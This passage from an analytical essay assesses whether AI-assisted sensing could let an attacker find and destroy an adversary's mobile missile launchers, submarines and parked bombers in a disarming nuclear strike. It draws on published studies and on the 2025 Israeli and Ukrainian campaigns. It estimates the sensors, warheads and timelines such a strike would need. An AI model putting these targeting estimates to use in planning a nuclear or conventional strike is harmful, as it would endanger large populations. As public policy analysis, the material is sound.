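The defender can also enclose the truck in flat, slightly tilted panels that reflect the radar beam away from the satellite. Li calculated that the attacker would need 50 satellites instead of 21 if the panels cut the radar reflection to a fifth of the original, and 200 if they cut it to a fiftieth.

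Li thought that numbers like these would make the system too expensive. His geometry holds up better than that judgement, since companies now operate thousands of communications satellites. According to Pimpale, the United States plans to start launching a new moving-target constellation in 2028. Radar satellites are still costly, however. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, Thomas MacDonald simulated several constellations against an opponent of equal strength and a weaker one. He modelled how an attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location would grow, then covered the uncertain areas with simulated warheads. Tracking launchers took 50 satellites or more, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. He still thought it unlikely to threaten the survival of mobile missiles, because the defender has countermeasures that are cheap or already available.

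Pimpale draws on MacDonald's later work but calls launcher detection the most likely to succeed technically of the five capabilities in the essay. They differ mainly over timing. MacDonald assumes that the defender has responded to the constellation, whereas Pimpale expects the response to take months and sees an opportunity for an attacker that builds its satellites in secret. Secrecy looks hard to maintain, because anyone with a suitable receiver can detect a radar satellite's transmissions and the American programme is already public. Pimpale also concedes that the basic capability does not depend on AI. A state could build the constellation today, and AI would mostly speed up manufacturing and help to combine images.

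Other sensors fill some of the gaps but have their own problems. Drones can watch a road for hours, but dozens would have to fly slowly through Russian or Chinese air defences, and the defender would treat their arrival as a warning. Hidden ground sensors can work where satellites can't see, but someone has to plant them, and if the defender found one, it would search for the rest. Signals intelligence can pick up a launcher's radio traffic, but a crew can receive orders without transmitting. Pimpale suggests looking for launchers in civilian dashcam footage, which would give occasional sightings at best.

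### What machine learning adds

All these sensors produce far more data than people can examine in time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, think that machine learning could in principle help states sift the data and find mobile missiles, but caution that a disarming strike has to work in real time. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on missile programmes, raised the same difficulty with Inside Science, asking whether the information could be combined very reliably and still reach the right people in time to act.

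Reliable image recognition matters because other heavy trucks far outnumber launchers. Suppose that 132 launchers are on the road among 100,000 other heavy trucks, and that a program recognises 99 percent of the launchers but also mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher. It would miss about one launcher and flag 100 other trucks. At 11 warheads per target, these false alarms would use up 1,100 warheads. If a better program mistook only one truck in ten thousand, false alarms would use up 110, saving the attacker about a thousand warheads.

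Keeping track of the launchers is just as demanding. If each launcher disappears from view ten times, behind trees or at junctions, and the attacker finds the right vehicle again 99 percent of the time, it would lose track of about 13 of the 132. At 99.9 percent, it would lose one or two. Better software could plausibly produce that improvement, which would matter a great deal to a leader willing to accept some retaliation. The one or two missing launchers would still worry a leader unwilling to accept any.

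Software could also help predict where launchers will go, so that an attacker could concentrate its sensors on the most likely roads. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) compares this to how Uber and FedEx send cars and aircraft to places where they expect demand. But a missile brigade makes far fewer trips for software to learn from than Uber's customers do, and its commander can choose routes at random, which those customers have no reason to do.

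### The hunts of 1991 and 2025

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers, and an American-led coalition with control of the air tried to stop it. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study that the US Air Force commissioned after the war, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Some of the targets were decoys or ordinary trucks. Aircrews saw a missile launch on 42 occasions, but they could locate the launcher well enough to release their weapons on only eight of them.

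Detection was easy on those 42 occasions because a rocket plume is visible from far away. The crews failed later, when they had to pick out a truck in the dark before it drove off. In a disarming strike, the plume would appear too late to help, because the missile would already have launched.

Sensors have improved greatly since 1991, and Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 gives some support to Lieber and Press's view that concealment is getting harder. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, credits Israel's combination of intelligence, unconventional operations and conventional forces with significantly reducing Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles. It concludes that mobile nuclear forces, above all China's, must adapt to a rapidly changing threat.

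Iran fired several hundred ballistic missiles at Israel during the twelve-day war, even though Israeli aircraft could return to western Iran day after day. An attacker on Russia or China would have to destroy the launchers within minutes. Israel also gained from every launcher it destroyed, however many were left, whereas an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power could face nuclear retaliation from any that survived.

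Israel's approach suggests that an attacker need not rely on spotting launchers from above. In *Countering Mobile Missiles*, Kemp describes shorter-range mobile missiles as complex systems that include command links and logistics as well as launchers, and recommends attacking them both before and after launch. Fuel trucks, communications vehicles and warhead transporters can all help reveal a launcher's position. They are also extra targets, and striking any of them early would alert the rest of the force.

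### How defenders can respond to each sensor

Most countermeasures work against particular sensors, and AI weakens some of them much more than others.

| Defender's response | What it works against | Main weakness | Would AI weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal mesh over roads | Radar | Cameras can see through it | Somewhat, by combining radar with other sensors |
| Opaque cloth over the mesh | Radar and cameras | Exhaust gases escape | Very little |
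| Sealed tunnels | Radar, cameras and gas detectors | Expensive and fixed in place | Very little |
| Decoy launchers | Nearly all sensors | They need crews and must move like real launchers | Yes, if they look or behave differently |
| Short moves at night, between satellite passes | Cameras and infrequent radar | Continuous radar coverage defeats them | Yes, by predicting where the launcher went |
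| Jamming | Radar | A jammer reveals its own position | Partly, through better signal processing |
| Attacks on satellites | All sensors in orbit | They are an act of war | Very little |

AI is most useful where a sensor has already collected the evidence and people are too slow to extract it. A cheap decoy launcher may fool an analyst looking at one picture, but a program that compares weeks of pictures could detect that it never stops for fuel. AI cannot help if a sheet of metal and cloth blocks the signal, because the sensor then has no evidence to collect.

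Combining sensors makes hiding harder, because the defender must defeat all of them at once. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* makes this argument about ships, where it is strongest because a metal ship stands out against water, while a launcher shares its road with other vehicles of similar size. But the attacker can wait, as Pimpale points out, until daylight and clear weather allow its cameras to find every launcher. That is more plausible for one region than for a country as large as China or Russia, where the whole force would have to be under clear skies at the same time.

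Mesh tunnels are cheap, and Ukraine has already tried them as protection against drones. Because metal mesh also blocks phone and navigation signals, Pimpale expects a government to build a few hundred miles of these tunnels on remote state-owned roads. The attacker might then develop a satellite that uses lasers to detect exhaust gases, which would take considerable research. The defender could respond by sealing the tunnels or using electric launchers, and would end up with something like the costly shelter schemes that the United States considered and abandoned for its MX missile in the 1980s.

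The short length of such a network is a serious weakness. A warhead with a lethal radius of 3 kilometres covers about 6 kilometres of road, so 80 warheads could cover 300 miles (about 480 kilometres) of mesh tunnel even if the attacker didn't know where any launcher was. Mesh gives no protection against blast. Pimpale expects many launchers in fully hardened tunnels to survive, especially if the attacker is short of warheads, but that depends on the tunnels being much stronger or much longer. A mesh network would need about 6,000 kilometres of road to absorb 1,000 warheads. Launchers that hide among ordinary traffic across a whole country avoid this problem, though they are easier to photograph.

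Jamming and attacks on satellites can give the defender time in a crisis. If the defender blinds the satellites for an hour, a launcher moving at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 5,000 square kilometres, and old sightings become almost useless. However, an attacker about to lose track of the launchers has a reason to fire at once.

### Survival without certainty

Mobile launchers can deter even if the defender is unsure that any would survive, provided the attacker is uncertain enough about destroying them all. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that retaliation was far from assured. Wu had argued in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that China relied on "first strike uncertainty", which means denying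 an opponent confidence that a disarming strike would succeed completely.

China's survival through those years is weak evidence for the theory, because possibly neither opponent wanted to attack. The theory applies well under the strictest standard of success, which requires the attacker to be sure of destroying all 132 launchers. It is less reassuring for China against a leader who would accept being hit by ten warheads and has good reason to think that only a few launchers have escaped.

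Wu (2019) considered it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles. It warned of arms races, because a country can offset better tracking by building more weapons. China's stockpile has already more than doubled since 2010.

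## Can every missile submarine at sea be tracked at the same time?

Seawater absorbs light and almost all radio waves, so the radars and cameras that search roads for trucks are little use for finding a submarine at depth. Sound travels much farther underwater, which is why navies have hunted submarines mainly by listening for them.

For each submarine, an attacker must detect a signal and identify the source as a missile submarine rather than a whale, a trawler or an attack submarine, which is built to sink ships and other submarines. It must then locate the missile submarine precisely enough to aim a weapon and trail it without a break until the attack. Finally, the attacker must sink every missile submarine on patrol within the same few minutes.

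### How fast a lost submarine disappears

A detection gives a position at one moment. A track is a running estimate of where the submarine is now, and it gets worse as soon as detections stop. The area grows as it does for a mobile launcher, except that the first fix may also be wrong:

area holding the submarine = π × (initial error + speed × time since contact)²

The table assumes that the submarine's first position is known exactly and that it moves at a quiet speed of 10 km/h. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a modern missile submarine within 2.25 miles (3.6 kilometres), an area of about 41 square kilometres. As with the launchers, the figures in the last column are minimums.

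| Time since contact | Radius | Area | Depth charges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 km² | 1 |
| 1 hour | 10 km | 314 km² | 8 |
| 6 hours | 60 km | 11,300 km² | 275 |
| 24 hours | 240 km | 181,000 km² | about 4,400 |

A missile submarine moving at 10 km/h can reach only a sixteenth of the area that a truck driving at 40 km/h could reach in the same time. A weapon that arrives within 15 minutes of a good fix would probably sink the submarine. Getting the next fix is harder. Suppose an attack submarine can detect the target 10 kilometres away and searches at 10 km/h, covering 200 square kilometres an hour. One hour after it loses contact, the area that could contain the target is already growing by more than 600 square kilometres an hour, three times as fast as the attack submarine can search.

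The first estimate of a submarine's position is rarely exact either. At its peak, SOSUS, the US Navy's Cold War network of seabed microphones, could locate a submarine to within about 97 kilometres, according to Finabel (2026), a European organisation for military cooperation. A circle of that radius covers almost 30,000 square kilometres, even before the submarine moves, so aircraft had to fly out and narrow down the search area.

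### How the United States trailed Soviet submarines

SOSUS worked because the deep ocean has a layer in which sound bends back towards the middle, so it can travel for hundreds of miles. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarine missiles had such short ranges that the boats had to come close to the United States. Boats from western Soviet ports passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where SOSUS microphones picked them up. American attack submarines then closed in and followed them, staying undetected because they were much quieter than their targets.

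In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green make the strongest historical case that missile submarines can be vulnerable. They argue that American intelligence had important, underappreciated success in tracking submarines and mobile missiles, and that scholars have been too quick to treat such forces as secure. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told interviewers that the navy could count the Soviet submarines and knew exactly where each one was, whether in harbour or on patrol.

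The Soviet navy responded with longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in bastions, areas of sea near home that its ships, aircraft and attack submarines could defend. These waters were often too shallow for the deep sound layer. In response, the United States towed microphones behind ships and tapped Soviet undersea communication cables, and Jeremiah's account suggests that it still located much of the fleet.

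This record shows that one navy can track another's missile submarines for long periods, but not that the United States could have sunk all of them at once. Jeremiah claimed only that his side could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet force at short notice, and nobody tested even that. A trailing submarine also risks revealing its position when it transmits, so a president ordering an attack might not know which crews had lost their targets in the previous few hours.

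The American advantage also depended on a large difference in noise. In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, considers it very unlikely that the United States will regain such an advantage over Russia or China. He points out that nuclear submarines are now so hard for other submarines to detect that they occasionally collide. Two missile submarines, the British HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

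### What passive sonar can hear

Passive sonar listens without revealing the listener. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study that estimated how far away American passive sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, between the East China Sea and the Pacific. In its model, an array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49. A large seabed array would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90. The strait is about 250 kilometres wide, so even the seabed array would leave gaps in coverage against a slow submarine. Shallower water would shorten the ranges.

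Detection also gives only a direction, or a direction and a rough estimate of distance. A trailing submarine has to take bearings from several positions to locate its target. To keep doing this for long, it must be able to move faster than the target while staying quiet.

Better signal processing can pick out fainter sounds from the noise, but lowering any detector's threshold to miss fewer submarines also produces more false alarms. A hypothetical network might divide three million square kilometres of sea into 30,000 squares and check each one every hour for five submarines. If it detected a submarine 90 percent of the time and falsely reported one in an empty square once in a thousand checks, it would produce four or five real contacts and about 30 false ones each hour. If the noise follows a bell curve, a stricter threshold could reduce the false contacts to about one every three hours,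 but the chance of detecting a real submarine would fall to 54 percent. At the original threshold, halving the submarine's signal would reduce the chance of detection to 18 percent.

False contacts cause more problems when software tries to join them into tracks. A few can line up by chance to look like the path of a submarine that isn't there, and the program may attach a real contact to the wrong path. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking programs can fail even with unlimited computing power. This limits what AI could do, because a better program can make fuller use of the sound that reaches the microphone but can't recover a signal already lost in the sea's background noise.

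AI should still help somewhat. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and only incrementally. Stefanick reports that neural networks work best when combined with models of ocean physics, and that they still perform worse as the signal weakens. Ocean warming may also make submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power*, a 2024 analysis, found that acoustic detection ranges were shrinking in most of the areas it covered.

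### How long a search would take

Stefanick's worked example shows how much a longer acoustic detection range would help the search. In it, five Russian or Chinese missile submarines each patrol a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres. The United States knows the boundaries and sends two attack submarines into each area, searching at 10 km/h with a detection range of 10 kilometres. There are no false alarms, and nobody tries to stop the search.

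If the missile submarines stayed still, the Americans would find all five in 63 days. Moving boats can slip into water that the searchers have already covered, so the chance of finding a given one is

1 − e^(−days ÷ 63)

and reaching 95 percent takes about 180 days. Stefanick puts the chance of finding all five by then at 77 percent, and at only about 10 percent after 60 days. A search that began the day before an attack would have less than a 2 percent chance of finding any particular boat.

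Doubling the detection range would be a considerable technical achievement, but it would only cut the 180 days to 90, which is still far too slow for a crisis. To reach the same 95 percent in ten days, the attacker would need either about 190 attack submarines (the US Navy had 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985) or a detection range of nearly 190 kilometres. Stefanick therefore concludes that the most plausible method is to start trailing each boat in peacetime, ideally as it leaves port, and to keep trailing it without interruption.

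### Active sonar gives the hunter away

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can detect a submarine that makes no noise. Pimpale gives a range of roughly 50 to 100 kilometres for low-frequency systems with mile-long towed arrays. Higher frequencies don't travel as far. Stefanick cites measurements from the Yellow Sea in which the range of one higher-frequency sonar varied between 3.5 and 5 kilometres with the season and the depth of the equipment.

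An active sonar pulse can be heard from much farther away than its echo can be used to detect a submarine. A missile submarine that hears the pulse can turn away, and in a bastion the defender's ships and aircraft can go after the source. The defender doesn't have this problem near its own coast. It can place loud transmitters in one spot and silent receivers in many others, so an intruding attack submarine that hears the transmitters still won't know where the receivers are.

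### Magnetic fields, wakes and lasers

Other sensors are designed to detect traces that quieting doesn't remove. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a conventional detector can measure this from about a kilometre away. In 2017 Chinese researchers developed a superconducting quantum sensor that could reportedly detect a submarine 6 kilometres away. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from six times as far away requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Extending the range from 6 to 60 kilometres would require another thousandfold increase in sensitivity, and natural variations and cheap decoys would then produce many more false alarms. Sanchez did not find that quantum sensors would improve detection. They would be most useful for confirming a contact that another sensor had already found, or for guarding a narrow passage.

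Pimpale is more hopeful about neutrinos, particles that leave a submarine's reactor and pass through water, steel and rock. A recent experiment detected reactor neutrinos with only 3 kilograms of material, whereas older detectors needed tons. But that detector was about 20 metres from the core of a large power station. At 20 kilometres it would receive about a millionth as many neutrinos, even from a reactor of that size. Pimpale's proposal depends on a quantum effect that might let a detector absorb neutrinos far more strongly, and he acknowledges that nobody knows whether such a detector is physically possible.

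Satellites appeal to an attacker because they could search a whole ocean without any prior information about where the submarines are. Radar can't penetrate the water, but a moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake that can spread upwards and alter the waves. American and Soviet scientists studied this effect for decades. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes, radar could sometimes identify the wake, but the chance fell dramatically if the wind was strong or if the submarine was slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are usually both.

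LiDAR, which times the reflections of laser pulses, doesn't depend on the submarine's speed. Pimpale gives a depth limit of about 200 metres and reports that China is working towards 500. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* traces the 200-metre figure to a US Navy programme that carries the laser on a helicopter, where detection is much easier than from orbit. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts to hit a submarine with three pulses while passing overhead. If the beam lit a strip 10 metres wide, the satellite would scan about 250 square kilometres of sea an hour, hardly more than one attack submarine covers in his search example. A wider strip would need proportionally more power.

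Clouds block the laser too, and on average they cover between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait. An attacker who waited for clear weather, as Pimpale again suggests, would need it over every patrol area at once. Neither lasers nor radar can search beneath the Arctic ice. Sanchez does not expect space-based sensors to improve detection.

### Can underwater drones keep up?

Drones are cheaper than attack submarines and quicker to build. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* questions whether navies can rely on submarines staying ahead of drones indefinitely. Pimpale expects AI to supply the judgement a drone would need to follow a submarine through shallow water or around obstacles, which seems reasonable. Energy is a harder problem. A Chinese study of one large drone with an improved power source calculated a range of about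 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h, but only 560 kilometres at 19 km/h. The drone could therefore follow a submarine for about 12 days at the lower speed, but for little more than a day at the higher one.

Several drones could take turns tracking a submarine if each could call its replacement. Stefanick assumes that a drone could signal over 10 kilometres, which he considers generous for a signal meant to stay secret. Placing drones 10 kilometres apart across 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones, plus more in transit and under repair.

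That estimate depends heavily on the signalling distance. If a drone could send a buoy to the surface and call for a replacement by satellite, a spacing of 100 kilometres might be enough, and the number would fall to about 1,000. The replacement could then need seven hours to arrive at 10 km/h, during which the first drone would have to keep contact, and each radio message would risk exposing the trail. But this relay seems less implausible than 100,000 drones, and a country with highly automated factories might be able to afford it. Small nuclear reactors would reduce the number of handovers, but Stefanick objects that quieting such a reactor would make the drone nearly as large and costly as an attack submarine.

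### Why bastions favour the defender

The defender can use nearly all of these sensors too, and more easily near its own coast, where it can run cables to shore, replace broken equipment and patrol with aircraft. For these reasons, Stefanick argues that new technology will protect missile submarines faster than it threatens them.

Part of his argument compares how quickly each side would detect the other. While an attack submarine searches for a missile submarine, it may pass the defender's sensors. Suppose that 20 seabed sensors can each detect the attack submarine within 5 kilometres. If it moves at 10 km/h, each sensor in effect searches 100 square kilometres an hour. Together the sensors search 2,000 square kilometres an hour, while the attack submarine searches 200. The defender would make the first detection about ten times out of eleven, and could improve the odds by adding sensors.

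Even a missile submarine that is being trailed can expose its follower by leading it through a field of friendly sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called delousing. Russia is also developing Surrogat, a drone that can imitate a submarine over a claimed range of 1,400 kilometres. If a searcher met one decoy for every ten hours of searching and spent five hours investigating it, the search would take 50% longer. Mines near the ports would also physically endanger the pursuers.

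Some of this evidence is weak, since it includes a Russian manufacturer's advertising and Chinese plans that may not have worked out. Horowitz (2026) warned in testimony to a US congressional commission that public information about China's underwater drones and its Transparent Oceans sensor programme is limited. Bastions also have drawbacks, because the attacker knows roughly where to look and the navy must commit ships and aircraft that it may need elsewhere.

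### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

Experts disagree about how long the oceans will continue to hide submarines. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, and Sanchez considers a threat to them highly unlikely in the coming decades. But in 2020, researchers at the Australian National University combined judgements about many detection technologies and found it likely, and from some perspectives very likely, that the oceans would become transparent by the 2050s, even allowing for countermeasures. An article in Asia Times suggests that AI and networked sensors could make them transparent as early as the 2030s.

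Stefanick's 20-year forecast ends in the mid-2040s, so it overlaps less with the Australian forecast than it seems to. A general forecast of transparency is also of little use in assessing an attack. If navies detected most submarines every few days, the ocean would be far more transparent than it is today, but each submarine could still move hundreds of kilometres between detections.

Pimpale's timetable is much shorter. He thinks a state with a large enough AI advantage could set up the necessary surveillance in two to four years. No single sensor would suffice, so satellites would supply possible positions, drones would investigate them, and software would combine the results with sonar data. In principle, requiring two sensors to agree greatly reduces false alarms. If two independent sensors each raise a false alarm once in a thousand checks, both will do so at once only once in a million.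 If each detects a real submarine 90 percent of the time, both will detect it 81 percent of the time.

This argument's weakness is that the sensors aren't independent. A submarine that goes deeper and slows down becomes harder to detect by its wake, its sound, laser and an aircraft's magnetic sensor, all at once. Pimpale doesn't estimate detection or false-alarm rates for the combined system, so it is hard to tell whether the system would find four out of five submarines or only one.

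Pimpale identifies a gap in Stefanick's case, which assumes that both sides' sensors and software will improve roughly in parallel. A large AI lead would make that assumption false. Pimpale adds that, even with advanced AI, the defender would need at least five to seven years to build new submarines. But decoys, jammers and new patrol routes take less time, and the defender would have some warning, because a surveillance system covering an ocean is hard to hide. Pimpale suggests secretly adapting communications satellites such as Starlink to detect radar echoes. This might conceal the satellites' purpose, but not the strong radar pulses that the method needs.

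### Three very different fleets

The difficulty varies greatly with whose submarines the attacker is looking for.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Probably the quietest | Newest boats may be close to American levels | Noisier, but improving |
| Patrol area | Tens of millions of km² of open ocean | About 3 million km², mostly Arctic seas and the Sea of Okhotsk | About 3 million km² of nearby seas |
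| Usually at sea | 8 to 10 | No estimate | One, with gaps |
| Main protection | Quietness and distance | Quietness, ice and a defended bastion | A defended bastion |

American missile submarines are by far the hardest targets. Their patrol areas are about ten times as large as the bastions, so Stefanick's search would take roughly ten times as long even if they were no quieter than their rivals. Cote (2019) notes that fears of transparent oceans have come and gone since the Cold War, and argues that they are as unfounded now as before, at least for the United States. Asia Times reports that China is expanding its network of undersea sensors around the South China Sea and the Luzon Strait, but the network threatens American attack submarines near China much more than missile submarines thousands of kilometres away.

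The public evidence on Russia's submarines is indirect. US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that the Borei class would be slightly noisier than Russia's Severodvinsk attack submarine, and an American general said in 2021 that the Severodvinsk was nearly on a par with American boats. If both judgements are right, a Borei would be much harder to trail than its Soviet predecessors. Russia also still operates several older Delta IV boats, which might be easier to follow.

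China's fleet is the most exposed in peacetime. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to count on finding them once a crisis began. He was arguing that the navy should follow each boat from the moment it leaves on patrol, though Pimpale takes his statement as a sign that the United States has lost its Cold War ability to track missile submarines. Following each boat is more manageable when only one is usually at sea. If China sent out four or five together in a crisis, the United States would need an attack submarine waiting for each of them, when it also needed those submarines to defend Taiwan and protect its aircraft carriers.

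## Can nuclear bombers be caught on the ground?

Bombers are much easier to find than submarines because they park on large airfields that commercial satellites can photograph. They are also fragile. In a 1983 study of American nuclear forces, the Congressional Budget Office assumed that a B-52 could withstand a blast pressure of only 1.5 psi, one two-thousandth of the usual figure for a modern silo. A bomber therefore has to be away from its base when the warhead explodes. To escape after a warning, it needs weapons on board, a crew close by, a quick take-off and enough flying time to get clear of the blast. It also helps if few other bombers are waiting for the same runway.

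### The race between missile and bomber

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and by then any bomber on alert would be long gone. Missiles from submarines near the coast are more dangerous because they arrive much sooner. The distance a bomber has covered when the warhead explodes is

escape distance = speed × (missile flight time − time from missile launch to take-off)

The timeline below combines the CBO's peacetime assumptions with a hypothetical attack on a base where 12 bombers stand on alert. The missile takes 10 minutes to arrive, the bombers average 8 kilometres a minute after take-off, and the warhead destroys any aircraft less than 12 kilometres away.

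| Minutes after missile launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The missile breaks the surface of the sea |
| 1:30 | The warning reaches the base |
| 6:30 | The first bomber takes off, and another follows every 15 seconds |
| 8:30 | The ninth bomber takes off, the last with time to escape |
| 9:15 | The twelfth bomber takes off |
| 10:00 | The warhead explodes |

Nine of the 12 bombers escape. The first is 28 kilometres away when the warhead explodes, but the twelfth has flown only 6 kilometres. If the crews were already in their cockpits and the first bomber left after 2.2 minutes, all 12 would escape. If the missile took only 7 minutes to arrive and the crews were no faster than in the table, none would escape.

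An attacker could also spread warheads over the area around the base, as it might against a mobile launcher. In the timeline, the bombers are somewhere within 28 kilometres of the runway. About six warheads could cover that circle, and two modern missiles could carry them. With the faster take-off, the circle's radius is 62 kilometres, and covering it would take at least 27 warheads.

### Cold War studies of short-warning attacks

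American strategists worried about their bombers before either side had long-range missiles. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) recommended 50 measures to give bomber crews more warning, help more aircraft escape and speed recovery after an attack. RAND researchers described the force as a small number of soft, poorly defended targets, and thought the Air Force might not recognise an attack in time even with better sensors.

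By the 1970s the main worry was submarine-launched missiles, and analysts disagreed about how to calculate the danger. In *Can Land-Based Strategic Bombers Survive an SLBM Attack?*, Nahin (1977) argued that a Brookings Institution study had misjudged the survival of the planned B-1 bomber, and offered an alternative analysis.

The CBO's 1983 study used a computer model in which Soviet submarines fired a missile every 15 seconds. Before each salvo, the model assigned missiles to the bases where they would destroy the most bomber weapons. The table gives the results for the 1983 force. The last column multiplies the survival rate by the share of bombers on alert, which was about 30 percent in peacetime and 95 percent in a crisis. The CBO assumed that all bombers not on alert would be lost.

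| Situation | Alert bombers that survive | Whole force that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 94% | 28% |
| Peacetime, first take-off at 9.9 minutes instead of 6.5 | 74% | 22% |
| Peacetime, faster missiles | 65% | 20% |
| Crisis | 85% | 81% |
| Crisis, faster missiles | 73% | 69% |
| Crisis, faster missiles, first take-off at 6.5 minutes instead of 2.2 | 16% | 15% |

The faster missiles fly a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and takes less time. The Soviet Union had not demonstrated such flights as of 1983. In a crisis, a slightly smaller share of alert bombers survives because the submarines in the model are 300 miles off the coast instead of 700, but far more of the whole bomber force survives because nearly every aircraft is ready to take off.

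Time affected bomber survival more than any other factor in the model. Adding several hundred warheads to the projected Soviet attack of 1996 lowered survival by only about three percentage points, whereas a 4.3-minute delay in the crisis case lowered it by 57 points for the 1983 force. The CBO warned that its inputs were uncertain and that the results were better for comparing cases than for predicting outcomes.

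Its model also assumed that the warning system would detect the attack. Lewis and Postol, writing after the Soviet Union broke up, pointed out that neither side could reliably detect long-range cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets that fly low. An attack with these might give no warning, so even crews already in their cockpits would have no reason to take off. That concern still applies because Russia's newest attack submarines carry Kalibr cruise missiles. Kristensen and colleagues put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres, which is enough to reach all three American bomber bases from the sea. The flight would take about three hours, and the missiles would have to go unnoticed for most of that time.

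### The end of bomber alert

During the Cold War the United States kept some of its bombers fuelled and armed near the runway with crews close by, a practice the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* calls day-to-day strip alert. For much of the 1960s it also kept about a dozen B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock. Two crashes, near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, scattered plutonium, and the Air Force stopped the routine armed flights after the second. President George H. W. Bush ended the ground alert in September 1991.

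American bombers are now normally unarmed, and only two of their three bases have nuclear storage. The third, Barksdale in Louisiana, is getting a new storage site. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 300 bomber weapons are at the bases and another 505 in a central store near Albuquerque. Many of the roughly 60 aircraft are unavailable at any given time. The last detailed treaty data, from September 2022, listed only 43 nuclear bombers as deployed.

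Kristensen and colleagues think about 200 of Russia's roughly 586 bomber weapons are at two bases, Engels near the Volga and Ukrainka in the Far East. Arming the aircraft could take hours or days.

China's small force of H-6N bombers has become more visible. The Aviationist (2026) described an official August 2026 video of an H-6N carrying what appears to be the JL-1, an air-launched ballistic missile. A social media post called the flight a nuclear patrol, but no one can tell from the outside of a missile whether it holds a nuclear warhead.

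If every bomber not on alert is lost, as the CBO assumed, a surprise attack today would destroy nearly all the bombers of any of the three countries. Pimpale makes this point in arguing that a surprise peacetime strike is the most feasible kind, since parked bombers are fixed targets. The argument is sound for bombers and hardly depends on AI, because the attacker already knows where the bases are and software can't make its missiles fly faster. But in a long crisis the United States could restore the readiness of the 1980s, so an attacker would have to strike before then.

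### Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked five Russian air bases with small drones in an operation known as Spiderweb. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, describes 18 months of planning. By Ukraine's account, lorries carried 117 drones close to the bases in wooden containers whose roofs opened by remote control. Pilots steered the drones over mobile phone networks, possibly from Ukraine. The SBU said some drones lost their signal and continued on a planned route with the help of AI.

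The SBU claimed to have destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft, but independent counts are much lower. Janes compared satellite images with video of the attack and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Militarnyi's *Operation Spider's Web* reported 13 destroyed at two bases. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* put the number at 15 on satellite images and up to 23 in drone footage. Part of the gap may exist because drones hit some aircraft without leaving damage large enough to see from space.

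Seven of the 12 aircraft that Janes counts as destroyed were Tu-95s, long-range bombers that can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Another four were Tu-22M3s, which have a shorter range, and the last was a transport plane. Russia therefore lost about a tenth of its long-range bombers in one day. It can't replace them quickly. Its air force received only two of the four new or rebuilt Tu-160s due in 2025, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

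The attack is good evidence that cheap conventional weapons can destroy parked bombers deep inside a nuclear power's territory, without the missile launches that warning satellites are built to detect. The CBO's model does not cover this danger. A drone launched a few kilometres from the runway could arrive before even a crew on alert had taken off.

Ukraine's drone attack is much weaker evidence that an attacker could destroy an entire bomber force on alert. All 12 confirmed losses were at two bases, Olenegorsk in the Arctic and Belaya in Siberia. The attack on Ukrainka failed because the munitions exploded on the way. Partial success was enough for Ukraine, as it was for Israel against Iran's launchers, but a disarming strike would have had to destroy the other nine-tenths of the bombers too. The Russian aircraft were standing in the open on a normal day of a long conventional war. In a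 nuclear crisis, some would have been in the air or at other airfields, guards would have been checking lorries, and a plan that took 18 months to prepare might have sent drones to empty parking places.

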